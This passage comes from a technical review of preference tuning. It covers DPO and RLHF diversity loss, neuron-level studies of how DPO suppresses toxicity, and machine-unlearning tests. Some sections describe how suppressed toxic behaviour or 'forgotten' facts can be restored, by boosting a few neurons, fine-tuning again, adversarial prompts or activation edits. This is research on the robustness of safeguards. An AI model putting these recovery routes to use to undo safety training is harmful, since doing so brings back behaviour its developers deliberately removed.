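Several results help separate these explanations, starting with an experiment on the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ brings the ideal policy closer to the reference model and, in the typicality formula, brings the power closer to one, so a stronger penalty should restore variety under both the target and the typicality accounts. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the variety of summaries for a given post fell further, and so did performance. Something in the optimization must have reduced variety, at least in that setting, which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

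They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that scores highest on the reward model used in RLHF. This doesn't update the language model. The resulting summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more varied, in both wording and content. The reward model's scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why RLHF summaries of different posts became more alike. But best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as likely, whereas RLHF has no such limit.

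The comparison of DPO with KTO also suggests that bias in the ratings doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. Such a bias should affect both methods, yet DPO reduced the variety of content far more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two methods may have changed the model by different amounts.

The Olmo models show that narrowing doesn't require biased preference ratings. Most of the Think model's loss of diversity came during SFT, before any training on preference pairs. In the Instruct series, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on the school mathematics problems, where the reward came from checking answers rather than from raters' tastes. Part of that drop came from removing errors. Models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, but they were much less accurate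 than the fully trained models, so they had probably changed less in every respect.

Typicality bias may well contribute to the loss of variety after preference tuning, but these results rule it out as the only cause. An exact match to the training target can't explain the results either, because the stronger penalty should then have helped preserve variety.

### Asking for several answers

If the rare answers have only become less likely, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for a list of answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They compared this with asking repeatedly for one answer and with asking for a plain list, keeping the total number of answers the same.

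One test used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. The models gave 100 answers to each question, in lists of 20 when the prompt asked for a list. Coverage is the fraction of the correct answers that appeared at least once. In a separate test, people compared two poems, stories or jokes at a time and rated how different they were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

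| Prompt | Coverage | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.10 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A plain list | 0.64 | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For factual questions and jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Once a model has written "California" in a list of different states, the next item has to be another state. Adding probabilities to the list made more difference for poems and stories, where a plain list barely helped.

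*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions. When Llama 8B could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.4% of them, and a version with probabilities covered 93.8%. For GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%.

Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect more from the probabilities. They show that sampling from a fixed list can at best give every item an equal chance, while a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's own distribution. But they show only that such a list exists, not that a tuned model will write it or that the probabilities it writes will be accurate.

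In creative writing, they report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That figure is based on a diversity score, so the answers may not appear in the same proportions as before. But the coverage results show that many of the missing answers remain available under a suitable prompt. This fits all of the explanations above, because they describe answers becoming less likely without requiring the model to forget them. The method also increased diversity in models that had only been through SFT, so its success is not specific evidence for bias in preference data.

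Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot by themselves solve the loss of diversity, partly because suppressing the Think models' written reasoning left their answers about as uniform. But the researchers still asked for one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether asking for several would help. They also cite a finding that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, cannot recover variety lost in training. Asking for a list changes the context in which the model chooses each answer, and the coverage results suggest that this can increase variety even when more randomness does not.

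## Is the suppressed behaviour removed from the model or only held back?

A tuned model may still contain answers that developers rejected on purpose, just as it can contain good answers that come back when a prompt asks for a list. Researchers have tested this by comparing networks before and after DPO, and by training models to forget particular facts and then checking whether the facts were still there. Most of this work finds that preference training leaves in place much of what produced the old behaviour, although on one test some preference methods came close to matching a model that had never learned the facts.

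### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the first detailed account, using DPO to make GPT-2 Medium write less toxic text. This is a small model with 24 layers, each of which adds something to the hidden state. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the hidden state $h$ when it does:

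$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i \qquad\qquad m_i = f(\langle h, k_i\rangle)$$

The function $f$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers. The model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so an active neuron makes a token more likely if the neuron's value vector points in the same direction as that token's unembedding.

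Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxic text by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the text is toxic. They used 561,808 labelled comments, and the probe was right 94% of the time on comments not used in training. The probe is a direction in the space of hidden states. They selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction, and the strongest of these promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's hidden state cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, which shows that the direction affects what the model writes.

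The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 preference pairs, each containing two continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while a control method pushed it toward the probe's toxic direction. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Because the same probe was used to generate the rejected responses and to identify the toxic vectors, this experiment was especially likely to find that those vectors matter.

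The weights barely changed. Each set of parameters, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active, which Lee and colleagues explain by a shift in the hidden state that reaches them. Suppose a toxic neuron's key vector is (1, 0) and the hidden state is (0.4, 2). Their inner product is 0.4, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the hidden state by (−0.5, 0), the inner product becomes −0.1 and the neuron nearly switches off, although its own weights haven't changed.

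This shift comes largely from neurons that were inactive on the toxic prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation, so moving its value vector in one direction pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. If 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05 and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction, together they push the hidden state by +0.05 along it. Training more than halved the toxicity score through many small changes like these, so high weight similarity is poor evidence that a model behaves as before.

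The published version of the study adds Llama-2-7B, whose neurons also have gates that can block their output. In this model, Lee and colleagues found that DPO turned off the toxic vectors mainly through these gates.

Strengthening only seven toxic neurons in GPT-2 after DPO, with no retraining, brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This shows that these neurons' vectors still work after DPO. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by avoiding them, because strengthening toxic neurons would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

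### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation with activation patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. If lower activation in these neurons were the main cause of DPO's effect, this change alone should have produced most of the drop in toxicity.

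It produced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop. The table gives toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the values for GPT-2 differ from those above:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
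| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

A narrower set, containing only neurons whose value vectors clearly promote toxic words, accounted for 0.4% to 20%. Toxic neurons mattered most in GPT-2, the model the original claim was based on.

The last column refers to four groups that cover a much larger part of the network. A neuron's value vector points either toward or away from the toxic direction, and its average activation before DPO is either positive or negative. In each of the four combinations, DPO can reduce toxicity by moving the activation the right way:

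| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect on toxicity before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Adds to it | Activation falls |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Subtracts from it | Activation falls further below zero |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Subtracts from it | Activation rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds to it | Activation rises toward zero |

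The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues describe belong to the first group. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons that helped reduce toxicity. Patching the first group alone lowered that model's score only from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas patching all four groups lowered it to 0.278.

Two signs can combine in only four ways, so every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell must belong to one of these groups. The evidence therefore comes from patching the groups, not from the sorting itself. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, patching reduced toxicity by more than DPO did. Yang and colleagues think this is because the groups exclude neurons whose contribution rose after DPO. Only 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and nearly all the others contributed more. The overall reduction is the difference between a large total decrease and a large total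 increase.

In a further test, adjusting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, without DPO, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though the text matched reference passages less well. This makes it plausible that small changes spread across the network are enough to reduce toxicity.

The test averaged each patched activation over many prompts, so it could miss changes that depend on the prompt. It also treated toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, a neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the neuron groups no longer made sense.

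Yang and colleagues correct an earlier account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but they do not suggest that the model has lost the ability to produce toxic text. They describe harmful capabilities as thinly masked and expect that small disturbances almost anywhere in the network could bring them back.

### Does DPO amount to one shift in direction?

A change spread over thousands of neurons can still be simple if they all push the hidden state in the same direction. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim that a push in one shared direction is nearly the whole effect of DPO. They start from the step described earlier, in which DPO favours one next token over another by moving the hidden state along the difference between the tokens' unembeddings, $u_w - u_l$. But this difference varies between token pairs, so the step does not give one direction for the whole model. *MetaSteer*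 (2026) adds that, for complete responses, the argument is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ.

To test whether the shifts agree across prompts, Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on conversations and on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each new prompt, they compared DPO's change to the final hidden state with the average change. Most cosine similarities were above 0.9. Adding the average change to the original model's hidden states made its answers score better and lowered their toxicity, but adding too much made the text drift away from what the prompt had asked for. Subtracting the average change from the DPO model's hidden states almost restored the original behaviour.

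High cosine similarity means that the shifts point in nearly the same direction, but they can still differ in length. DPO could therefore have learned when to apply the shift as well as its direction, for example by making it long after a harmful request and short after a harmless one. If every prompt instead produced exactly the same shift $v$, each token's logit would change by $\langle u_t, v\rangle$ regardless of the prompt, so DPO would only have made some tokens more likely everywhere and others less likely. Such a model could refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones only if the original model already leaned more toward refusal on the harmful ones.

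The reversal is also less surprising than it first seems, because subtracting the average change must return the average hidden state to where it was, and if the individual changes are nearly parallel, most of the individual states will return too. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to behave and not to believe. Their measurements support the claim that the change at the last layer is simple, but they ran no test that would distinguish a belief from a behaviour.

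These results fit reasonably well with the neuron studies. Lee and colleagues also saw a consistent shift in the hidden states at layer 19 of GPT-2, and Yang and colleagues showed that many neurons could contribute to such a shift. It is less clear how far this shift extends beyond toxicity and general helpfulness.

The change may also be shallow in that it mostly affects how a harmful answer begins, and does little to the model's predictions once it has started one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, the DPO gradient in safety training stays concentrated on the first few tokens of a response.

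### Training a model to forget

Removal is hard to test with toxicity because a useful model has to recognize toxic text. It is easier to test with facts, because researchers can compare a model that has learned them with one that has not. In machine unlearning, developers try to make a trained model forget chosen facts and keep everything else.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to this task. It treats the true answer $y_f$ as a rejected response and has no preferred one. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) derives the loss by deleting the preferred response's term from DPO. With $\Delta(y_f)$ for the change in the answer's log-probability, as before, the loss for one answer is

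$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta \Delta(y_f)}\right)$$

NPO pushes down the answer's log-probability with strength $2\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_f))$. This equals 1 at the start and, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, drops to about 0.095 once the log-probability has fallen by 30. Gradient ascent, an older method that trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text, pushes at full strength indefinitely and eventually ruins the model. NPO's weight shrinks only as the forgotten answer becomes less likely, whereas DPO's depends on the margin. NPO also has no upward push that could cancel the softmax terms, so squeezing may be a greater risk than in DPO.

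The experiments below use several variants of the two methods. SimNPO drops the reference model and divides the response's log-probability by its length. IdkDPO uses ordinary DPO pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to the true answer. AltPO instead rewards plausible alternative answers.

### What would count as removal?

A model is usually said to have unlearned facts if nobody could distinguish it from one trained without them. Giving the true answer a very low probability isn't enough, because the facts may still be present in the hidden states. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) devised a score to test whether they are, in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

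The test uses three versions of a model. The full model was trained on all the facts, the retain model was trained without the facts to be forgotten, and the unlearned model is the full model after unlearning. Copying the retain model's hidden states into the full model at a given layer lowers the log-probability of the true answer, and the size of the fall shows how much the full model depended on knowledge at that layer. The test then repeats this with the unlearned model's hidden states. If unlearning removed the facts, the fall should be just as large. If the facts are still there, the full model can use them from the copied states, so the fall will be small.

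In one example, the true answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearning method was IdkDPO. At layer 13, the retain model's states lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, or 23% as much. The average score across layers, weighted towards those that held more of the knowledge, was 0.209, where 0 means the fact is intact and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain model. A simpler method, which converts each layer's hidden state directly into token predictions, gave 0.801 for the same fact. IdkDPO had apparently changed the representation so that this method could no longer decode it, although the later layers of the full model still could.

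The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The score that best separated models trained on the facts from models that had never seen them was 0.77. These are the averages for the best version of each method, chosen without using this score:

| Method | Training signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Imitate "I don't know" | 0.251 |
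| NPO | Push the true answer down | 0.619 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | Push the true answer down, adjusted for length | 0.739 |
| AltPO | Favour plausible alternatives | 0.816 |

IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the same replacement answer, but IdkDPO also penalizes the true answer and scores much higher. This suggests that penalizing a response can change the model more deeply than teaching it a replacement. The comparison isn't exact, because each method used its own best settings.

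AltPO scores above the threshold, and so does another version of NPO with a higher learning rate, at about 0.82. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress outputs while the hidden states keep the knowledge. These two scores suggest that the conjecture is too broad, at least for invented facts in a small model. Facts that appeared in thousands of documents during a model's original training could be harder to remove.

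Any test of whether knowledge remains in a model needs a comparison with a model that never saw the data. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, a probe could still recognize a "forgotten" class of images from the hidden states. But a probe also did fairly well on a network that had never trained on that class, because features learned from other images helped it recognize the class. A successful probe alone therefore doesn't show that the original knowledge has survived.

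### When forgotten facts return

Fine-tuning a model again after suppression gives more practical evidence. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts with DPO, NPO and three other methods, then fine-tuned it again. Much of the forgotten knowledge came back. Fine-tuning on the facts could simply have retaught them, but knowledge also returned in most of the models after fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions. These instructions were unrelated to the forgotten facts, so the most natural explanation is that the models still contained the facts and the new training disturbed whatever was holding them back.

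Lee, Kim and Jo found that after one pass of training on the forgotten facts, unlearned models could state them again much more readily than the retain model, which had not been trained on them before. If the facts had been fully removed, both should have learned them at a similar rate.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for suppressed knowledge without retraining the model. They gave a model a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, then the same question with the identifying name replaced, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Across ten models, measures based on these differences clearly separated Harry Potter from the invented authors in TOFU. But a model may recognize a famous name without remembering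 the facts asked about, so the differences could partly reflect familiarity with the name.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. Gradient ascent and DPO left this pattern largely intact. In one gradient-ascent run, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell to zero while the pattern hardly changed. A method that directly distorts hidden states disrupted the pattern more but did not erase it.

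The pattern only moderately predicted whether someone could recover the knowledge. More scattered directions correlated with less recovery when the researchers supplied helpful context (−0.51), but related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery when they used adversarial prompts (+0.45) or altered the model's activations (+0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that recovery through context needs one coherent direction, whereas the other two methods benefit from having many. The adversarial prompts never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, whichever unlearning method it had undergone, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

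### Does any preference method meet the standard?

No preference method in these studies has met the full standard, which is to make a model indistinguishable from one that never learned the facts. AltPO and the stronger version of NPO passed one internal test, using a small model and invented facts. Models trained with them would also have to relearn the facts no faster than a model that never learned them, resist other ways of recovering the facts, and answer reworded questions much as that model does.

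A method can also fail by suppressing an answer too much. A model that never learned the answer to a yes-or-no question may still guess correctly half the time. If unlearning drives the probability of the correct answer close to zero, the model differs from one that never learned it, and its avoidance of the answer may reveal what the answer is. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found systematic changes in next-token predictions after NPO, which can help reveal that a model has undergone unlearning. *H2DF* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by training toward a target range of loss on the forgotten examples, so that their probability doesn't keep falling.

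The toxicity studies can't apply this standard because they compared each model only with its own earlier version, not with a GPT-2 trained without toxic text. They can show that DPO left toxic vectors in place and that those vectors still worked, but not what the network would look like if it had never learned the behaviour.

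## When one wording is rejected, do its paraphrases become less likely?

A response of a few sentences might have a log-probability of −120, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵². If a model answered the same prompt a trillion times, the chance of that exact response appearing even once would be about 10⁻⁴⁰, so users wouldn't notice any difference if training suppressed only that string.

Preference training does change what users see, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score. The exact rejected strings were far too rare to explain this drop, so training must have made other toxic text less likely. This reasoning doesn't apply to very short answers, because a bare "Yes" can be likely enough that suppressing it alone changes what users see.

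Some of this spread happens automatically because many responses share an opening. For example, the rejected response might be "Yes, about 90% of the brain lies idle", from a model that begins its answer with "Yes" 20% of the time. If training lowers that to 2% and leaves the later predictions unchanged, the log-probability of every answer that begins with "Yes" falls by 2.3, including the rejected one. If training instead lowers the probability of "idle" after the seven words before it, the change affects only answers that open with those seven words.

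A paraphrase such as "That's right, people leave nine-tenths of the brain unused" starts differently from the rejected response, so it could gain some of the probability that "Yes" loses. Whether it becomes less likely depends on how the parameter changes that suppress the rejected response affect the paraphrase.

### Tracking rephrased responses during training

The most direct test comes from Ren and Sutherland's training runs described earlier, with 5,000 preference pairs and 500 tracked prompts. They ran the test on both UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant.

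They also tracked two ChatGPT rephrasings of each preferred and each rejected response. They asked ChatGPT to keep the meaning of the first but change as many words as possible, and to keep the format of the second but change the meaning as much as possible. In the example they print, ChatGPT barely followed the second request. A user wants to remove cigarette odour from a room, and the rejected response offers more help if the user describes the situation. The rephrasing that should have kept this meaning begins "Should you share details of your circumstances", and the one that should have changed it begins "If you share your circumstances with me". Both go on to promise further help. If the example is typical, both kinds of rephrasing are paraphrases in the ordinary sense.

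During DPO, all of these responses became less likely. The probability of the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the preferred response, and finally the preferred response itself. Ren and Sutherland report the same order for both datasets and for models of different sizes. The order also held whether they ran zero, one or ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

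### How a push on one text reaches another

Gradient similarity explains this effect. As shown earlier, a third response becomes less likely along with the rejected one when their gradients overlap strongly enough.

Ren and Sutherland describe this overlap with the neural tangent kernel, a table of inner products between the gradients of the logits for two texts. In the simplest case, where the model makes a single prediction, training on a text $u$ changes the log-probabilities for another text $o$ by

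$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

- $G(u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for $u$. It determines how the step pushes those logits.
- $K(o,u)$ is the kernel. It turns a push on the logits for $u$ into a change in the logits for $o$, and is large when the two depend on the same parameters in similar ways.
- $A(o)$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities, which takes account of the softmax.

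The paper first illustrates this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the answer "4" for images of a 9, because the network processes the two shapes similarly. It has little effect on images of digits that look very different. By analogy, a language model would process a response and its paraphrase similarly, so training on one would also change the probability of the other.

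This account assumes that the relative strength of these influences stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel directly for the digit network. Doing so for language models would take far too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on the kernel's size and found that the bound's relative values stayed fairly stable.

The earlier worked example can show how these overlaps produce the observed order. Its preferred and rejected gradients can be written as (1, 0) and (1.6, 1.2). The other three gradients in this table are invented, and one DPO step has these effects:

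| Response | Gradient | Overlap with $g_w$ | Overlap with $g_l$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| Paraphrase of the preferred | (1, 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.84 | −0.84 |
| Unrelated text | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 1.76 | −0.96 |
| Paraphrase of the rejected | (1.5, 0.8) | 1.50 | 3.36 | −1.86 |
| Rejected | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.60 | 4.00 | −2.40 |

The unrelated text also becomes less likely, because its gradient overlaps more with the rejected response's gradient than with the preferred response's.

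### Why a falling paraphrase proves little

Every kind of response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely during DPO, so the paraphrases of the rejected response might have lost probability only as part of that general decline.

Comparing the two sets of rephrasings is more informative. ChatGPT wrote both sets from the same instructions and for the same prompts, and neither set was in the training data. A general decline should lower both by similar amounts. If the rephrasings of rejected responses fall further, the most likely reason is that training affects rephrasings differently depending on which response they resemble. In the worked example, the difference is −1.86 − (−0.84) = −1.02, so a little over half of the fall in the rejected response's paraphrase is specific to it.

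Either push could still have caused this difference. Perhaps the upward push on the preferred response spread to its rephrasings and slowed their decline, while the downward push on the rejected response hardly spread. Supervised fine-tuning pushes only upward, so its results help separate the two effects. Ren and Sutherland compared the rephrasings with a baseline response that the original model had written. When they fine-tuned on the preferred response, its rephrasings declined more slowly than the baseline, while the rejected response's rephrasings declined at about the same rate as the baseline. When they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rejected response instead, the pattern reversed, and the rejected response's rephrasings declined slightly more slowly.

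Those results are also relevant to suppression. For a small enough step, raising a response's likelihood and lowering it have equal and opposite effects on any other text, because both effects depend on the same inner product of gradients. If fine-tuning on a rejected response makes its paraphrases more likely, penalizing that response should make them less likely. Over many steps this symmetry may fail, since repeated penalties can squeeze the distribution in ways that repeated rewards do not.

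The spread was weak, however. During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of good rephrasings of the preferred response rose slightly and then fell, even as that of the preferred response kept rising. Over the same period, the model gave steadily more probability to preferred responses from other training questions. Training on a response apparently raised the probability of its exact wording, even after a different question, more than it raised the probability of a paraphrase after the same question.

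### What else could separate the two sets

ChatGPT's writing style complicates the comparison between a response and its paraphrase. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a response, the likelihood of other ChatGPT texts, even ones with quite different meanings, rose more than that of the original response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model has characteristic idioms that act as a kind of fingerprint.

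A shared style can't easily explain why one set of ChatGPT rephrasings fell faster than the other. If anything, it should make the two sets fall at more similar rates and hide part of the effect. But style could help explain why the rejected response fell faster than its own rephrasings. The rephrasings might have fallen more slowly because they were in ChatGPT's style, as well as because training did not penalize them directly.

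Length could have the same effect. ChatGPT was told to output a "sentence", although many UltraFeedback responses are much longer. In the fine-tuning charts for UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities of the rephrasings lie roughly between −110 and −200, and those of the original responses between −200 and −400. The rephrasings were probably much shorter, and a shorter text has fewer tokens that can lose probability. Per-token averages would have made the speeds easier to compare.

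The data may also have narrowed the difference between the two sets. The rejected responses in these datasets are often reasonable answers that merely lost a comparison. In the cigarette example, the preferred and rejected responses both ask the user for more information, so a paraphrase of either is close to both. Pairs that contrast a true answer with a false one might separate the two sets more clearly.

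These results also don't directly measure how often users see a behaviour, which depends on the wordings the tuned model would choose. ChatGPT's rephrasings are very unlikely strings, with log-probabilities well below −100, so the argument at the start of this section applies to them too. A drop in the probability of a few such paraphrases makes it more plausible that the behaviour becomes rarer, but its rate could stay the same if other wordings became more likely.

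### Semantic spillover

Kim and colleagues found that the effect spread in a setting where most text did not become less likely. Their experiment with single training steps, mentioned earlier, used 64 prompts with preferred and rejected responses from GPT-4o. For each prompt, they added an independent answer with different content and style, and a version of the preferred response edited by hand with synonyms, small rephrasings and punctuation changes.

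After a training step on a single pair, the edited version became more likely along with the preferred response, but the probability of the independent answer hardly changed, so a general rise or fall can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues call this influence between responses "semantic spillover". Their mathematical analysis had assumed that training could change each response's probability separately, and so predicted no change for a response missing from the data. They attribute the extra effect to the way language models represent related text.

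The experiment does not fully justify the word "semantic". An edited version that keeps most of the original words is similar in both wording and meaning, and either similarity could have caused the effect. Kim and colleagues also did not edit the rejected response, so they did not measure whether suppression spreads. The symmetry of small steps suggests that it would, at least for paraphrases this close to the original.

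### Does the implicit reward rank new wordings correctly?

Other researchers have studied whether a DPO-trained model's implicit reward, $\beta\,\Delta(y)$, is higher for good responses than for bad ones when both are new. They measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

The usual comparison is with an explicit reward model of the kind used in RLHF. It starts from the same language model, but computes a score from the hidden state at the end of the response:

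$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here $u$ is a list of numbers that the model learns along with its other parameters. Rafailov and colleagues left this comparison to future work.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit rewards on several preference datasets, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, neither was clearly more accurate. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across five kinds of shift between training and test data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

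One of these tests used prompts from the same source as the training data but responses from a different model. The implicit reward again did worse. But responses from a different model differ in content as well as wording, so this was not a test of paraphrases.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, did test paraphrases. Their first experiment used statements about personality and asked models whether they agreed. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, each in one of four fixed wordings. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, then replaced the responses with new wordings:

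| | Agreement (preferred) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" (or "sure") | "Considering the statement, I say no" (or "never") |
| Training | "In my view, the answer is yes" (or "sure") | "My judgement: no" (or "never") |
| Test | "My response would be certainly" (or "absolutely") | "I lean toward not really" (or "nope") |

Their second experiment used ordinary data. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 200 test pairs with as little of the original wording as possible. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the meaning. GPT-5 mini marked only 9 of all 400 paraphrases as doubtful.

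| Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, training wordings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, new wordings, training prompts | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Agreement, new wordings, new prompts | 1.00 | 0.019 |
| UltraFeedback, original wording, new prompts | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased, new prompts | 0.687 | 0.579 |

In the agreement test, the implicit reward was higher for the wrong paraphrase about 98% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had moved the paraphrases in the opposite direction from the wordings it used.

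The 2% score may be partly an accident of wording. The agreeing test responses all begin with "My", and so do half of the disagreeing training responses. Training to reject "My judgement: no" makes "My" a less likely first word, which also lowers the probability of "My response would be certainly". The disagreeing test responses begin with "I", which opens none of the training responses. This would be a clear case of the implicit reward depending on words rather than meaning, as Razin and colleagues argue. But the test used only two new wordings on each side, and different openings might have given a much higher score, so the result may be weak evidence of how paraphrases behave in general.

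On UltraFeedback, the implicit reward ranked paraphrases slightly better than chance. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 0.067 and the explicit reward's by 0.065. The implicit reward was about 0.11 less accurate than the explicit reward on both the original wording and the paraphrases. But its advantage over chance fell by nearly half, from 0.146 to 0.079, while the explicit reward's fell by about a quarter.

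Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on the original test set to wording too, since a new example can resemble the training data in meaning but use different words. Both kinds of reward ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the implicit reward's accuracy of 0.646 on new pairs suggests that it had learned much that was specific to the training text. Lin and colleagues saw no such gap on new examples from the training dataset. They used more responsive settings for the implicit reward, including a larger $\beta$, and the size of the training set may also have mattered.

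A third experiment found a larger difference between the explicit and implicit rewards. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, both scored about 0.97 on similar test pairs. On another collection of mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 0.988 and the implicit reward 0.515. Razin and colleagues treat the second collection as a change in wording, but its problems were different too. The implicit reward did better after training on UltraFeedback, scoring 0.737 on the same collection, compared with 0.513 for the explicit reward.

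### Why wording has so much influence

Razin and colleagues explain the failure by working out how one training step changes the reward of an unseen response. They hold the hidden states fixed to simplify the analysis, so training can change the explicit reward only through $u$ and the implicit reward only through the unembeddings.

For the explicit reward, one step changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

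$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

The tokens do not appear in this formula, so if the hidden state after "certainly" resembles the one after "yes", training on "yes" will also raise the score of "certainly". The hidden states in the agreement test had the structure this requires before any preference training. A direction in them that separated the training responses also ranked the paraphrases correctly in all cases for the instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for the others.

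The implicit reward works differently. Take responses of one token and suppose that "No" is preferred to "Yes". As described earlier, the softmax terms cancel when both tokens follow the same prompt, so one step adds to the logit of "No" and subtracts from that of "Yes". With a step of size 1, the probabilities of four possible answers might change like this:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
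| Yes (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Certainly | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| No (preferred) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Nope | 0.05 | 0.06 |

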